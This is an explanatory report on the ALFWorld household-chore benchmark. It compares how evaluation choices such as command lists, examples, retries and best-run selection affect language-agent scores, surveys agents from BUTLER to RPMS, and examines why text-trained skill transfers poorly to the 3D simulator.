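| Imitation, wrong reply shown | 26.69% | 75.55% | 4.90% | 40.15% |

Without the list, the untrained model succeeded in three of 17,536 attempts. All three were lamp tasks, the only type that doesn't end with placing an object. The model seldom got far enough to place anything, since 98% of its steps produced no working command. Even with the list, 63% of its steps failed. A model that fails this often is probably struggling to write commands in the required form, so its score is weak evidence of whether it knows how to clean a cup.

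The list helps some agents more than others. Among the three versions trained with GRPO, the one rewarded for true replies scored highest with the list (37.30%) and lowest without it (8.95%). Without the list, 65% of its steps failed, compared with 50% for the version rewarded for wrong replies. The coin-flip version had the lowest one-attempt score of the three with the list but solved the most games over 64 attempts. A paper that ran only one of these four tests could have reported a different winner.

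The results also weaken the idea that these agents improve because they learn how the household works. Training on wrong replies cut the model's accuracy at predicting the game from 57% to 27%, but lowered its one-attempt score with the list by less than three points. The audit found that all the trained versions considered more alternative commands while reasoning and got stuck in loops less often, which helps whether or not their predictions are right.

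Some of the list's benefit may also come from information it leaks about objects the agent has not yet seen.

### What else is in the prompt

Two papers can test the same model with the same kind of list and get very different scores. Shalev and colleagues also tested the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with the list, and allowed it only 25 steps. It solved 78.1% of pick-and-place games, compared with 30.48% in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* Averaged over the six task types, the scores are about 36% and 11%, even though Shalev and colleagues used the shorter step limit.

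Shalev and colleagues keep the whole episode as a running conversation and ask for a line of thought followed by a line with the command. The other study puts only the most recent steps into a single prompt and requires special tags around the reasoning and the command. The published results don't show which of these differences matters most, but together they account for about 25 points, nearly as much as the gain from the best training method in the table above.

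#### History

Some agents see only their last two steps, and others see the whole episode so far. BUTLER had a summary that it updated at each step and a queue of its most recent distinct observations. An agent that has opened ten drawers but remembers only two can easily reopen the others, which uses up steps. We expect this to hurt performance most in large rooms and on pick-two tasks, where it helps to remember where a second object was.

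An agent that sees its full history may not use it. All of *EVOKE*'s agents saw the whole episode, but the other trained copies revisited places about three times as often as the main agent.

#### Examples matched to the task

Researchers often put solved games into the prompt as examples, either general ones or ones that match the agent's task type. ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model writes down its reasoning before acting, used matched examples with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from that year. Choudhury and Sodhi ran the newer GPT-4o in the ReAct style, but with one general set of instructions.

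GPT-4o did better overall, with a success rate of 65.7% against the older model's 57%. But the older model solved 83% of heating tasks to GPT-4o's 56.5%, and 76% of cooling tasks to GPT-4o's 52.4%. It also did slightly better on cleaning tasks. These three task types have a hidden middle step, such as a trip to the microwave, which a matched example spells out. Because the two runs used different models, the comparison can't measure the effect of the examples precisely. Still, a weaker model seems unlikely to win on exactly these types if the examples made no difference.

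#### Hints

Written advice can have a similar effect. In Shalev and colleagues' experiments, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B read transcripts of three or five games and rewrote the playing copy's instructions. It did this ten times, with new games each time, and the playing copy's weights never changed.

With the original instructions, the model solved 13.3% of cooling tasks. With the best rewritten instructions, it solved between 38.8% and 49.2%, depending on how many transcripts the second copy read and whether it had been trained for the job. One of the rewritten prompts includes advice to consider the fridge when an object needs cooling. An agent given this advice is taking a different test from one without it, because much of the difficulty of the cooling task is working out that a fridge cools things.

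### Retries, best runs and repeated attempts

Some evaluations help the agent after it has chosen a command. BUTLER, for example, automatically retries after a failed command. Other programs correct a command's wording or restrict the model to commands on the list. *EVOKE* does none of this, so a misspelt command uses up a step.

Choosing which run to report can also raise a score. In each run, Shalev and colleagues reported the best of ten rewritten prompts, chosen by its score on the same games. On cooling tasks, the original prompt averaged 13.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs. The best of ten equally good prompts would typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, or roughly 20%, so luck explains only a small part of the rise on these tasks. On pick-two tasks, the original prompt averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the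 best of ten equally good prompts would score about 38%. The rewritten prompts scored between 28.3% and 42.5%, so most or all of that gain could be luck.

Choosing between versions of a trained model raises the same problem. Choudhury and Sodhi trained their model in rounds, and its score on the unseen games was 91.0% after the first round, 83.6% after the second and 91.8% after the third. Its best score on the seen games, 96.4%, came after the first round. The paper's summary of results lists the 91.8% and the 96.4%, which come from different versions of the model.

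Studies score repeated attempts at the same game in different ways. Zhu and colleagues play each game three times and average the results, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Other studies count a game as solved if any attempt succeeds. With three attempts per game, an agent with a 50% chance of winning on every attempt would score about 50% by the first method and 87.5% by the second.

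The 64-attempt scores in the table above are of the second kind. They also show how unevenly a model's wins are spread across games. If the untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an 11.48% chance on every game, it would have solved 99.96% of them within 64 attempts. It solved 56.20%, so it must have won some games fairly often and had almost no chance on many others.

Repeated attempts are not always labelled as such. *SKILLREVISE* (2026), a method for improving an agent's written guidance, normally runs a task, revises the guidance if the agent fails, and runs the same task again. It allows up to three revisions and keeps the best result, so its score should be compared with success within four attempts rather than one.

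### What to check before comparing two numbers

*EVOKE* is a good example because it describes its test almost completely. It gives the number of games of each type in both sets. The policy sees the goal, the full history and the list, and always writes its most probable command, with no correction. Each trained model plays with three random seeds, and the paper takes the median, then averages the medians over separate training runs. It uses the model from the end of training and, for its own agents, reports averages both over games and over task types.

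The table sets this protocol beside those of two other papers that use Qwen2.5-7B.

| What to check | *EVOKE* | *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* | Shalev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 140 seen and 134 unseen, scored separately | 274, apparently both sets together | ALFWorld's evaluation games, scored by task type |
| Step limit | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| List of commands | shown | shown in one test, withheld in another | shown |
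| History | everything so far | most recent steps | everything so far |
| Advice in the prompt | none specific to the task | none specific to the task | none at first, then rewritten after each batch of games |
| Attempts per game | three, summarised by the median | 64 | one for each prompt |
| Reported score | average over training runs | share of attempts won, and share of games won at least once | average for the original prompt; best of ten for rewritten prompts |

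Readers can correct for some of these differences. If a paper gives scores for all six task types, they can recompute the average over games or over types. A score under a short step limit is a minimum for the same agent under a longer one. For example, Zhu and colleagues' best agent, which uses a 4B-parameter model, solved 91.0% of the unseen games within 30 steps. *EVOKE*'s 3B agent solved 91.0% within 20 steps and 91.8% within 50, so the two agents' scores at a limit of 30 would differ by at most about one game.

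The other differences have no such correction, because a reader can't work out what an agent would have scored without the list, with a shorter history or without a hint. The number of games also needs checking, even in a careful paper. Choudhury and Sodhi give 139 seen and 134 unseen games in their text but 140 and 136 in a caption, and their unseen scores fit 134.

Gains over a standard baseline can also be hard to compare, because papers report different scores for the same baseline. Zhu and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, and it averaged 42.4% over the six types of unseen task. *EVOKE* lists 74.4% for GRPO on the same model and the same 134 games. Zhu and colleagues' own method averaged 66.8% with this model, which is 24 points above their GRPO baseline but below the one in *EVOKE*.

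The agent GRPO produces also depends on the starting point, the length of training and the prompts. Zhu and colleagues' 4B model solved 49.3% of the unseen games when they ran GRPO on it directly, and 71.6% when they first trained it to diagnose errors in recorded games and then ran GRPO.

Comparisons are most reliable when one team runs both agents under the same protocol, with several training runs each. Even then, some variation remains. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* copied the evaluation from the paper that introduced the true-reply reward. The original paper reported 13.0% for the untrained model and 32.6% for the trained one. The repeat gave 11.5% and 37.3%, a difference of almost five percentage points for the trained model.

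## How have language agents scored on the text version?

The best text agent of 2020 solved 37% of the unseen games, and several systems of 2026 solve more than 95%. Agents have become much better at the game, but researchers have also begun to help them with solved examples of the same chore, second attempts at the same game, and written rules about how the household works.

### Imitating an expert

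BUTLER's text agent learned by imitating ALFWorld's hand-coded expert. The obvious way to do this is to record the expert's games and train a network to reproduce each command, but the recordings don't cover situations that follow the network's mistakes, because the expert never makes those mistakes. Once the network has opened the wrong drawer or misspelt a name, its next command is close to a guess.

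DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from 2011, avoids this problem by letting the learner play. For every situation the learner reaches, the expert program supplies the command it would have used. DAgger adds these commands to the training data, which gradually come to cover the learner's own errors.

Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent this way on all six task types, for 100,000 episodes. When it always used its most probable command, it solved 19% of the seen games and 22% of the unseen ones. A copy trained only on recordings solved 10% and 9%.

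The better-known scores, 40% in seen rooms and 37% in unseen rooms, include BUTLER's automatic retries after failed commands. The retries used alternatives from beam search, which keeps several likely sentences as candidates while the network writes. More than half of BUTLER's wins in seen rooms depended on these retries. Much of its difficulty was therefore in writing valid commands, which is weak evidence of whether it knew how to do the chore.

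A network that already writes English starts with an advantage on the text version. In 2021, Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web text, on ALFWorld's 3,553 training tasks. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fine-tuned model performed much better than BUTLER.

### Writing thoughts between commands

ReAct involves no training on the game. Yao and colleagues put two solved games into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and let it play a new one. At any turn, the model may write a thought instead of a command. The thought is added to the text the model reads before its next move, but it changes nothing in the room.

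People wrote the thoughts in the solved games to split the goal into stages, mark a stage as done, choose the next stage, or guess from common sense where an object might be, for instance that a spray bottle is likely to be in a cabinet or on the countertop. The thoughts are sparse, and their timing is left to the model.

The team annotated three training games for each task type and put two of them in each prompt. Counting both orders, this gave six prompts per type, so PaLM played the 134 unseen games six times. It also played with the thoughts deleted from the same examples. The runs with thoughts solved between 48% and 71% of the games, with an average of 57%, while the best run without them solved 45%.

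The table gives the scores for each task type. The last column gives the overall score for all 134 games, calculated from the six type scores.

| Agent | Pick and place | Clean | Heat | Cool | Lamp | Pick two | Overall, as published | Overall, from the six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTLER | 46% | 39% | 74% | 100% | 22% | 24% | 37% | 51% |
| Actions only, best of six | 88% | 42% | 74% | 67% | 72% | 41% | 45% | 63% |
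| ReAct, average of six | 65% | 39% | 83% | 76% | 55% | 24% | 57% | 57% |
| ReAct, best of six | 92% | 58% | 96% | 86% | 78% | 41% | 71% | 75% |

Only the row of averages adds up. BUTLER's 37% belongs to the single agent trained on everything, but its six type scores belong to six separate agents, each trained on one type. ReAct also received examples of the right type for every game, so 51% is the fairer figure to set beside it. The lead of ReAct's best run then shrinks from 34 points to about 20, and its average run leads by about six. (The reason Yao and colleagues gave for leaving GPT-2 out of the table was that it had trained on all task types, but so had the BUTLER agent behind the 37%.)

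The two "best of six" rows seem to use the best prompt for each task type, while the published overall score comes from the best complete run. With the best prompt for each type, the gap between prompts with and without thoughts is 12 points instead of 26. Thoughts still helped in all six paired runs, by 33% to 90% in relative terms, but the choice of examples mattered about as much.

The 57% average is PaLM's, though later comparisons sometimes credit it to text-davinci-002. *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026), a paper about putting written rules in the prompt, lists text-davinci-002 at 78.4% and PaLM at 70.9%. It describes both as single runs, although PaLM's is the best of six.

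### Do the thoughts do the work?

Yao and colleagues attributed their result to interleaving reasoning and action, so that the agent's thoughts guide its next commands and the game's replies guide its next thoughts. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested that explanation in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They kept ReAct's code and changed only the solved examples.

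One version moved all the thoughts to the start of the example, so that the model planned first and then only acted. Another replaced each thought with a stock phrase with no information about the task. Others swapped one or both examples for games of a different type, or replaced the names of things in the examples with synonyms, such as "oven" for "microwave". The two GPT-3.5 models were meant to play all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60, ten of each type.

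| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Thoughts without content | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| One example of another type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
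| Both examples of another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Interleaving did not help the three OpenAI models, which scored 17 to 20 points higher when the thoughts came first. Claude won four fewer games with the thoughts first, which could be chance. The content of the thoughts seemed to make little difference to the OpenAI models' scores, but Claude fell from 34 wins to 18 when the thoughts were empty. That drop is too large to be chance, so the conclusion that the content is irrelevant holds for three of the four models.

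Every model scored far lower when neither example matched the task type. GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 52% of pick-two games with pick-two examples but 9% with examples of moving a single object, although a pick-two game only requires doing that twice. It solved 18% of simple placing tasks with matching examples and none with heating examples, even though heating tasks end with placing an object. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly copying from similar examples.

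The study's baselines are low. GPT-4 solved 23.3% of the games, while Zhen and colleagues quote results of around 65% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Something in the setup, perhaps the limit of 100 tokens on each reply, may have held the chat models back. Some of the GPT-3.5-Turbo scores, including 46.6% and 1.6%, are impossible on 134 games but possible on 60, so that column probably mixes two sample sizes. The study also has no action-only version, so it can show that the position and wording of thoughts matter less than Yao and colleagues believed, but it can't measure what a model loses by having no thoughts at all.

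Newer models depend less on examples matched to the task, as Choudhury and Sodhi showed by running GPT-4o with one general set of instructions. For the models of 2022 and 2023, though, a ReAct score mostly measured how well a model could follow a worked example of the same chore in a new room, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than planning.

### Trying the same game again

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets an agent retry a game it has failed. The model reads the record of the failed attempt and writes a note about what went wrong and what to do differently, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Yuan and colleagues list Reflexion with GPT-3.5 at 97% after 11 rounds, and RAFA, which repeatedly replans with GPT-4, at 99% after eight.

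These scores give the share of games that the agent solves in at least one attempt, so they are not directly comparable to the 71% for ReAct. Retries raise that share even for an agent that learns nothing. An agent with an independent 27% chance of solving a game on each attempt would reach 97% after 11 attempts. Measuring what the notes add requires a comparison with the same model given as many retries but no notes.

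Retrying also removes much of the search, because the objects are in the same places the second time. A note that the mug was not in the first six drawers can save up to 12 commands. A robot in a real kitchen could use such a note the next day if nobody moved the mug. But the method also requires a signal that the agent has failed, which the game provides and a real kitchen might not.

### Training on demonstrations, then on wins and losses

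From 2024 on, the highest-scoring small models were trained on the game. Choudhury and Sodhi's Llama3-8B learned much as BUTLER did, with GPT-4o in place of the expert program. The main difference was that Llama3-8B could already interpret and generate English before this training.

Many teams now use demonstrations only as the first stage of training. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes a typical example. The team replayed the hand-coded expert's plans and kept the successful games, about 1,000 of them, averaging 17 actions each. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model plays the games itself and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. Unlike BUTLER's network, a language model writes enough valid commands for reinforcement learning to get started.

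A win or a loss is still little feedback for an episode of up to 50 commands, so the team added partial credit. Winning earned 1.0, taking and placing an object 0.25, and taking, treating and placing one 0.35. An agent that only picked something up got 0.03, and one that went ten or more actions without taking or moving anything lost 0.05. Without these rewards, the small models kept looking around the room and never did the chore.

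GRPO, the usual baseline in this literature, avoids the need to design such rewards. The agent plays the same game several times, typically eight, and training compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt *i* receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the reward, usually 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If two attempts out of eight win, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each win gets about +1.73 and each loss about −0.58. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in the winning attempts more likely and everything in the losing ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses 16 games with eight attempts each for every update and makes 250 updates, which comes to 32,000 episodes.

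An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a game if it wins all eight attempts or loses all eight. GRPO also gives every command in an attempt the same credit, so if the agent searches well and finds the cloth but doesn't wash it, GRPO penalises the search as heavily as the mistake.

#### How GiGPO credits single steps

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), or GiGPO, adds a second comparison, between single commands. As *State2State* (2026) explains the method, GiGPO looks for situations that occur in more than one attempt at the same game. It then groups the commands that the agent chose in that situation and compares them. The total advantage of a command is

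A(command) = A(episode) + ω × A(step)

where A(episode) is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, A(step) comes from the comparison within the situation, and ω sets the weight of the second term.

Suppose that in the game with the clean cloth, three of the eight attempts reach the countertop and pick up the unwashed cloth. Two of them go to the sink and win. The third goes straight to the bathtub and loses, and the five attempts that never found a cloth also lose. GRPO gives every command in the third attempt −0.58. If we score each command by whether its attempt won, the step comparison covers only the three commands typed at the countertop with the cloth in hand. Going to the sink gets +0.71 and going to the bathtub gets −1.41. With ω = 1, the bathtub command ends up at about −2, while the earlier commands that found the cloth get none of that extra penalty.

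GiGPO needs no additional games for this because it uses overlaps that already occur in training. ALFWorld suits it well because the game generates its text from templates, so two attempts that reach the same situation produce exactly the same sentence. Such exact matches would be rare in views of a real room.

GiGPO's published score with a 7B model is 90.8%, with a spread of 1.3 points. A variant that doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation scored 90.2%. With a 1.5B model, the two versions scored 86.7% and 86.1%. All four scores are below the 91.8% that Choudhury and Sodhi reported a year earlier, though the tests may differ in other ways. GiGPO doesn't need the stronger teacher, only the game's report of whether the agent won.

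#### Advice that the agent writes for itself

*ECOS*, a November 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues, extends the comparison to situations that are similar but not identical, provided that the same commands are available in both. It uses the result to check advice that the model writes for itself. The model plays each game eight times, writes a reflection on each attempt, and condenses the reflections into short guidance. A copy of the model that is given this guidance then rates the commands the agent typed, and training makes the agent more likely to choose commands that the copy rates highly.

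The guidance can be wrong, and without a check its errors feed into the next round. By the end of training, only 47% to 53% of the guidance agreed with how the games had turned out. *ECOS* strengthens the guidance towards commands that did better than their alternatives and weakens the rest, which raised agreement to 57% to 74%. Without this feedback, the 3B model scored 6.5 points lower on ALFWorld.

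The trained agents play without written guidance. Across the six types of seen task, the 3B agent averages 90.5% and the 7B agent 93.3%. On the unseen set, they score 11.0 and 7.6 points higher than GRPO agents trained and tested in the same way. Training takes about 30% longer than with GRPO. It also begins with reflections and guidance that GPT-6.1 wrote for 200 training tasks, so the method still relies on a stronger model at the start.

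### When a task type is missing from training

Verma and colleagues found that prompted models failed when the examples came from another type of chore. In *Evolving-RL*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test by training Qwen2.5-7B on four task types and holding out the lamp and pick-two tasks as "unseen". The scores are consistent with the usual 134 games in new rooms, so the agent faced unfamiliar rooms in every game and unfamiliar chores in 35 of them.

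An agent trained with ordinary GRPO solved 79.9% of games overall, but its success rate was 96.2% on the four familiar task types and 33.7% on the other two. It could find and deliver one object almost every time, but it won only 12.9% of pick-two tasks, which require doing so twice in one episode.

Evolving-RL trains one model both to write "skills" and to play games using them. After an attempt at a game, the model writes several candidate skills, which are short texts on what to do and how to recover from errors. It then plays a set of similar games with each skill in its prompt. Each skill's reward is the average success rate in those games, which are also used to train the model as a player.

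| Qwen2.5-7B | Four trained types | Lamp and pick two | All 134 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.9% | 27.4% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 96.2% | 33.7% | 79.9% |
| Trained to play with skills, but not to write them | 98.2% | 70.3% | 90.9% |
| Evolving-RL, no skills in the test | 97.4% | 81.1% | 93.1% |
| Evolving-RL, with skills in the test | 98.6% | 88.6% | 96.0% |

Most of the improvement on the held-out chores comes from playing the game with varied advice in the prompt, whether or not the model also learns to write better advice. When the agent is tested without skills, this accounts for 37 of the 47 points gained. Fan and colleagues think the model absorbs general procedures this way, but the changing prompts may instead just keep it from settling on one routine for each familiar goal.

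Before the test that gave the 96.0% score, the agent may collect skills from training games of the two held-out types, so it has practised those chores even though its weights have not changed. The 93.1% score is the better measure of what it learned from the other four types.

### Prompted models in 2025 and 2026

Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with ReAct prompting on their 109 unseen games, and it won 77 (70.6%). PaLM's best run three years earlier scored about the same, but GPT-5-mini is a much cheaper kind of model. Asking GPT-5-mini to criticise and revise its own commands before sending them lowered the score to 62.4%. Jiang and colleagues found that the revisions often rested on wrong assumptions about the environment, which the model then relied on over its observations.

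ACCORD, their own method, gives the agent facts instead of criticism. Before each action in ALFWorld, a second model reads the history and reports the agent's location, what it is holding, which objects it has seen and where, and which receptacles it has not visited. The second model may use "look", "inventory" and "examine" to fill gaps, but it must not recommend a move. The agent then reads the report and chooses its action again.

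GPT-5-mini rose 7.4 points to 78.0%. Qwen3.5-27B gained the same amount, as did the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, which went from 33.0% to 40.4%. Each gain is a net eight games, which could be luck in one comparison but is less likely to be luck in all three. A person would keep a running list of where things are in mind without effort, but these models evidently did not always do so, even with the whole history in their context.

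An analysis of 30 of GPT-5-mini's failed games supports this. In 20 of them, the agent had seen the object it needed but failed to pick it up, to heat, cool or wash it, or to deliver it. In eight, it had not found the object, or had found only one of two. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that tunes an agent's prompts and settings automatically, instead attributes 89% of the failures on its 134 games to poor search or running out of steps. Both accounts can be right, since an agent that sees the mug but wanders until it runs out of steps fits the larger group in each. *HarnessX* also attributes about 7% of failures to an added rule that helped on some tasks but made the agent skip a valid action or stop searching too early on others.

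#### Written rules

The highest single-attempt score for a prompted model comes from RPMS, a system by Yuan and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, on all 134 unseen games with a limit of 50 steps. It won 116 games (86.6%) with ReAct prompting and 132 (98.5%) with RPMS.

RPMS adds a manual that people wrote for the game. Some of its rules are general, such as looking on open surfaces before opening containers. Others describe the household, including where food is usually found. The rest cover ALFWorld's quirks. For example, heating an object takes a single command and leaves it in the agent's hand, so the agent should not put it in the microwave. The prompt also includes a record of the agent's state and relevant notes from games in the seen set.

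With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the agent won 48 games without help, 68 with the rules alone and 55 with the notes alone. Adding the rules turned 36 losses into wins and 16 wins into losses, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). The benefit of the notes is less certain, since using them alone cut wins on lamp tasks from ten out of 18 to two. Four versions of the system used both rules and notes, and they won between 64 and 80 games depending on how they settled conflicts between the two. The headline figure of 59.7% is the best of these four results on the test games themselves.

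Yuan and colleagues also report that their agents took fewer steps. The agents saved steps by winning more often. Yuan and colleagues partly credit failing sooner, but their averages don't support that. With the rules alone, the agent took an average of 14.7 steps in the 68 games it won and 32.1 steps over all games, which leaves 50 steps for each of the 66 failures.

A score of 98.5% shows that a strong model with an accurate manual can play this game almost perfectly. Without the manual, the same model failed about one game in seven. An agent in an unfamiliar house would have no manual unless someone wrote one or the agent worked it out itself.

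#### The range of scores in late 2026

The table sets these results beside the main trained agents. The step limits and prompts differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| System | Model | Help or training | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, run by Jiang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | prompt only | 109 unseen | 70.6% |
| ReAct, run by Yuan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | prompt only | 134 unseen | 86.6% |
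| ACCORD | Qwen3.5-27B | state report before each action | 109 unseen | 88.1% |
| *ECOS* | Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning with self-written advice | 140 seen | 93.3%, averaged over types |
| Evolving-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning on four task types, skills in the test | 134 unseen | 96.0% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | hierarchical reinforcement learning | 134 unseen | 97.8% |
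| RPMS | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | hand-written rules and notes | 134 unseen | 98.5% |

Small models trained on the game do as well as much larger ones that were not. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained open models by reinforcement learning on five tasks, including ALFWorld, and report in *AgentRL* that these models clearly beat GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. One model trained on all five tasks matched five models trained on one each. The larger models are far more capable in general, so an ALFWorld score is a poor way to rank models unless they have had the same preparation.

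The prompted scores in the table come from models that are about a year old, and current frontier models would probably do better without any manual. The test has little room to show that improvement, because a score of 98.5% means losing only two of the 134 games. A fixed search script with no language model can win all 134.

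## Does skill learned in text carry over to the 3D simulator?

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld to find out whether an agent that learned household chores in text could then do them in a simulated room. In 2020, their agent BUTLER solved 35% of the unseen tasks in text but only 10% in the simulator, with no further training in between. Their other experiments help explain the 25-point drop, though not always in the way the paper does.

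### How BUTLER sees and moves

BUTLER has three parts, called vision, brain and body. The brain is the text agent, which learned by imitating the hand-coded expert. It reads and writes only sentences, and the other two parts translate between those sentences and the simulator.

The vision part is Mask R-CNN, a 2017 neural network that finds the objects in an image, names the class of each one and marks the pixels it covers. Shridhar and colleagues took a version already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 50,000 images from ALFRED's training rooms. It recognises 73 classes of object. When BUTLER goes to a receptacle, opens it or examines it, a template turns the detector's findings into a sentence that names the receptacle and lists each object on it with a number, in the same form as the text game's descriptions. After other commands, such as taking or heating something,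 BUTLER gets a stock confirmation if the command worked and "Nothing happens." if it didn't.

The body is a controller that turns each typed command into movements. For "go to countertop 1", it looks up the countertop in a map that the team supplied before the episode. The map gives a place to stand, a direction to face and a camera tilt for every receptacle. The controller finds the shortest route there with A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and follows it in a series of forward moves and turns, without checking the camera on the way. For "take cloth 1 from countertop 1", it sends the simulator a pick-up action and the pixels that the detector marked as cloth 1.

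BUTLER is given the map, which Shridhar and colleagues call a strong assumption. It never has to find the fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen or work out where it can stand, so the simulator test covers recognising and handling objects in a new room, but not exploring the room.

### From 35% to 10%

For the transfer test, the team tested the runs that had scored best on the evaluation tasks in text three times in the simulator and averaged the results. They also tested BUTLER-Oracle, a version that gets the true list of objects from the simulator and jumps straight from place to place.

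| Test (one agent for all task types) | Seen | Unseen | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% | |
| Simulator, perfect detection and movement | 37% | 26% | objects have sizes and obey physics |
| Simulator, full BUTLER | 19% | 10% | Mask R-CNN and the path planner replace the perfect versions |
| Simulator, full BUTLER, human-written goals | 8% | 3% | people's own wording replaces the goal templates |

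(The 37% given earlier for BUTLER on unseen text games comes from a run that the team chose by its training score.)

Shridhar and colleagues attribute the first drop to physical differences between the two worlds, missed detections and collisions. Missed detections and collisions can't be causes, because the oracle version has perfect detection and never walks anywhere. That leaves mostly the physical differences. For example, the text game lets the agent put any object in any receptacle, while in the simulator a large pot may not fit in the microwave. Luck probably accounts for some of the drop too, because the team picked these runs for doing well in text, and any luck in those results would not carry over to the simulator.

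The second drop, from 26% to 10%, comes from imperfect detection and movement together. The team didn't test perfect detection with ordinary movement, or the reverse, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point drop each caused. The last drop is the easiest to explain because only the wording of the goal changes.

### Six specialists

The agent that produced those figures did poorly even in text. The team also trained a separate agent for each task type, and these did far better in the text game. The table gives their scores in unseen rooms. The last row, calculated for this report, is an average weighted by the number of unseen tasks of each type.

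| Task type | Text game | Perfect detection and movement | Full BUTLER | Full BUTLER, human-written goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 50% | 31% | 24% | 10% |
| Examine in light | 39% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean and place | 74% | 41% | 22% | 22% |
| Heat and place | 83% | 60% | 16% | 5% |
| Cool and place | 91% | 27% | 19% | 17% |
| Pick two and place | 65% | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| All six | 68% | 35% | 16% | 10% |

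Even with perfect detection and movement, the specialists score 33 points lower in the simulator than in text, while the single agent scores nine points lower. The specialists' combined lead over the single agent shrinks from 33 points in text to nine in the simulator under those conditions, and to six with full BUTLER. If stronger agents followed the same pattern, most of a gain in the text score would not carry over to the simulator.

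The text column overstates the specialists' skill, though, because it uses the runs with the best evaluation scores. The runs chosen by training score average 51% in text rather than 68%, and the paper doesn't report their simulator scores.

Heating and cooling are similar tasks, but BUTLER's success rate drops most at different stages. On heating tasks, it falls from 83% in text to 60% in the simulator with a perfect detector and controller, then to 16% when BUTLER has to use its own. On cooling tasks, it falls from 91% in text to 27% in the simulator even with a perfect detector and controller. A crowded fridge with no space for another object might explain the drop in cooling, but that is a guess, because the team didn't break down the failures by cause.

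### What goes wrong

Missed detections are more harmful than they might seem. The text game always lists everything on a countertop, so an agent trained there is likely to treat an unlisted mug as absent. If Mask R-CNN misses the mug, BUTLER moves on to the next cabinet and may never come back.

Collisions are a problem because the controller follows its planned path blind. If something blocks it, the text agent learns that nothing happened, but not what was in the way. In *Acting with Language*, a doctoral dissertation that looks back on the project, Shridhar (2023) concedes that a text-only controller can hardly correct errors in the descriptions or movements, and doubts whether planning can be entirely separated from sensing and acting.

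A single command in the text game, such as "heat mug 1 with microwave 1", can also stand for several actions in the simulator, any of which can fail. The scores above give a rough idea of the effect. Full BUTLER succeeded 77% as often as the version with perfect detection and movement on pick-and-place tasks, and 27% as often on heating tasks. If every command in the shortest solution were equally likely to fail, and one failure lost the game, a failure rate of about 6% per command would explain the pick-and-place result, while the heating result would need about 20%. This estimate ignores searching and retries, but the greater length of heating tasks alone doesn't seem to account for the difference. The heat command itself may be especially likely to fail, or the objects in kitchens may be harder to detect.

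Shridhar and colleagues' rule-based expert succeeded more often in the text world than in the 3D simulator, so even a perfect learner would do somewhat worse in the simulator.

Shridhar also notes in his dissertation that language can't describe everything an agent needs to know, a limit that a better detector wouldn't remove. Words can convey that noodle dough needs stretching, but not exactly how to stretch each piece. Flour, water and steam don't divide neatly into objects for a detector to list. ALFWorld has no chores like these, so its scores don't show how much this limit matters.

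### Would it be better to train in the simulator?

One way to deal with the differences between the text world and the simulator is to train in the simulator from the start. Shridhar and colleagues compared agents trained for 50,000 episodes entirely in text, entirely in the simulator, or in a mixture with 75% in text. They tested all three in the simulator with perfect detection and movement.

| Where the agent trained | Training tasks | Seen | Unseen | Episodes per second |
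|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 21.6% | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Text only | 23.1% | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| Mixture | 11.9% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

Text-only training did best in new rooms and was about seven times faster than training in the simulator. Running 50,000 episodes would take a little over two hours in text and more than 15 hours in the simulator. Text games are also easier to run in parallel. Because the comparison gives each agent the same number of episodes rather than the same number of hours, it may understate the practical advantage of text.

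None of these agents learned from images. Even the simulator-only agent read text descriptions, which were generated with perfect object detection. The experiment therefore compares training environments, not text with images. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that practising in text lets the agent concentrate on the task, without failures in execution or by the expert it imitates. They also say that the simulator-only agent quickly overfits to the rooms it trained in.

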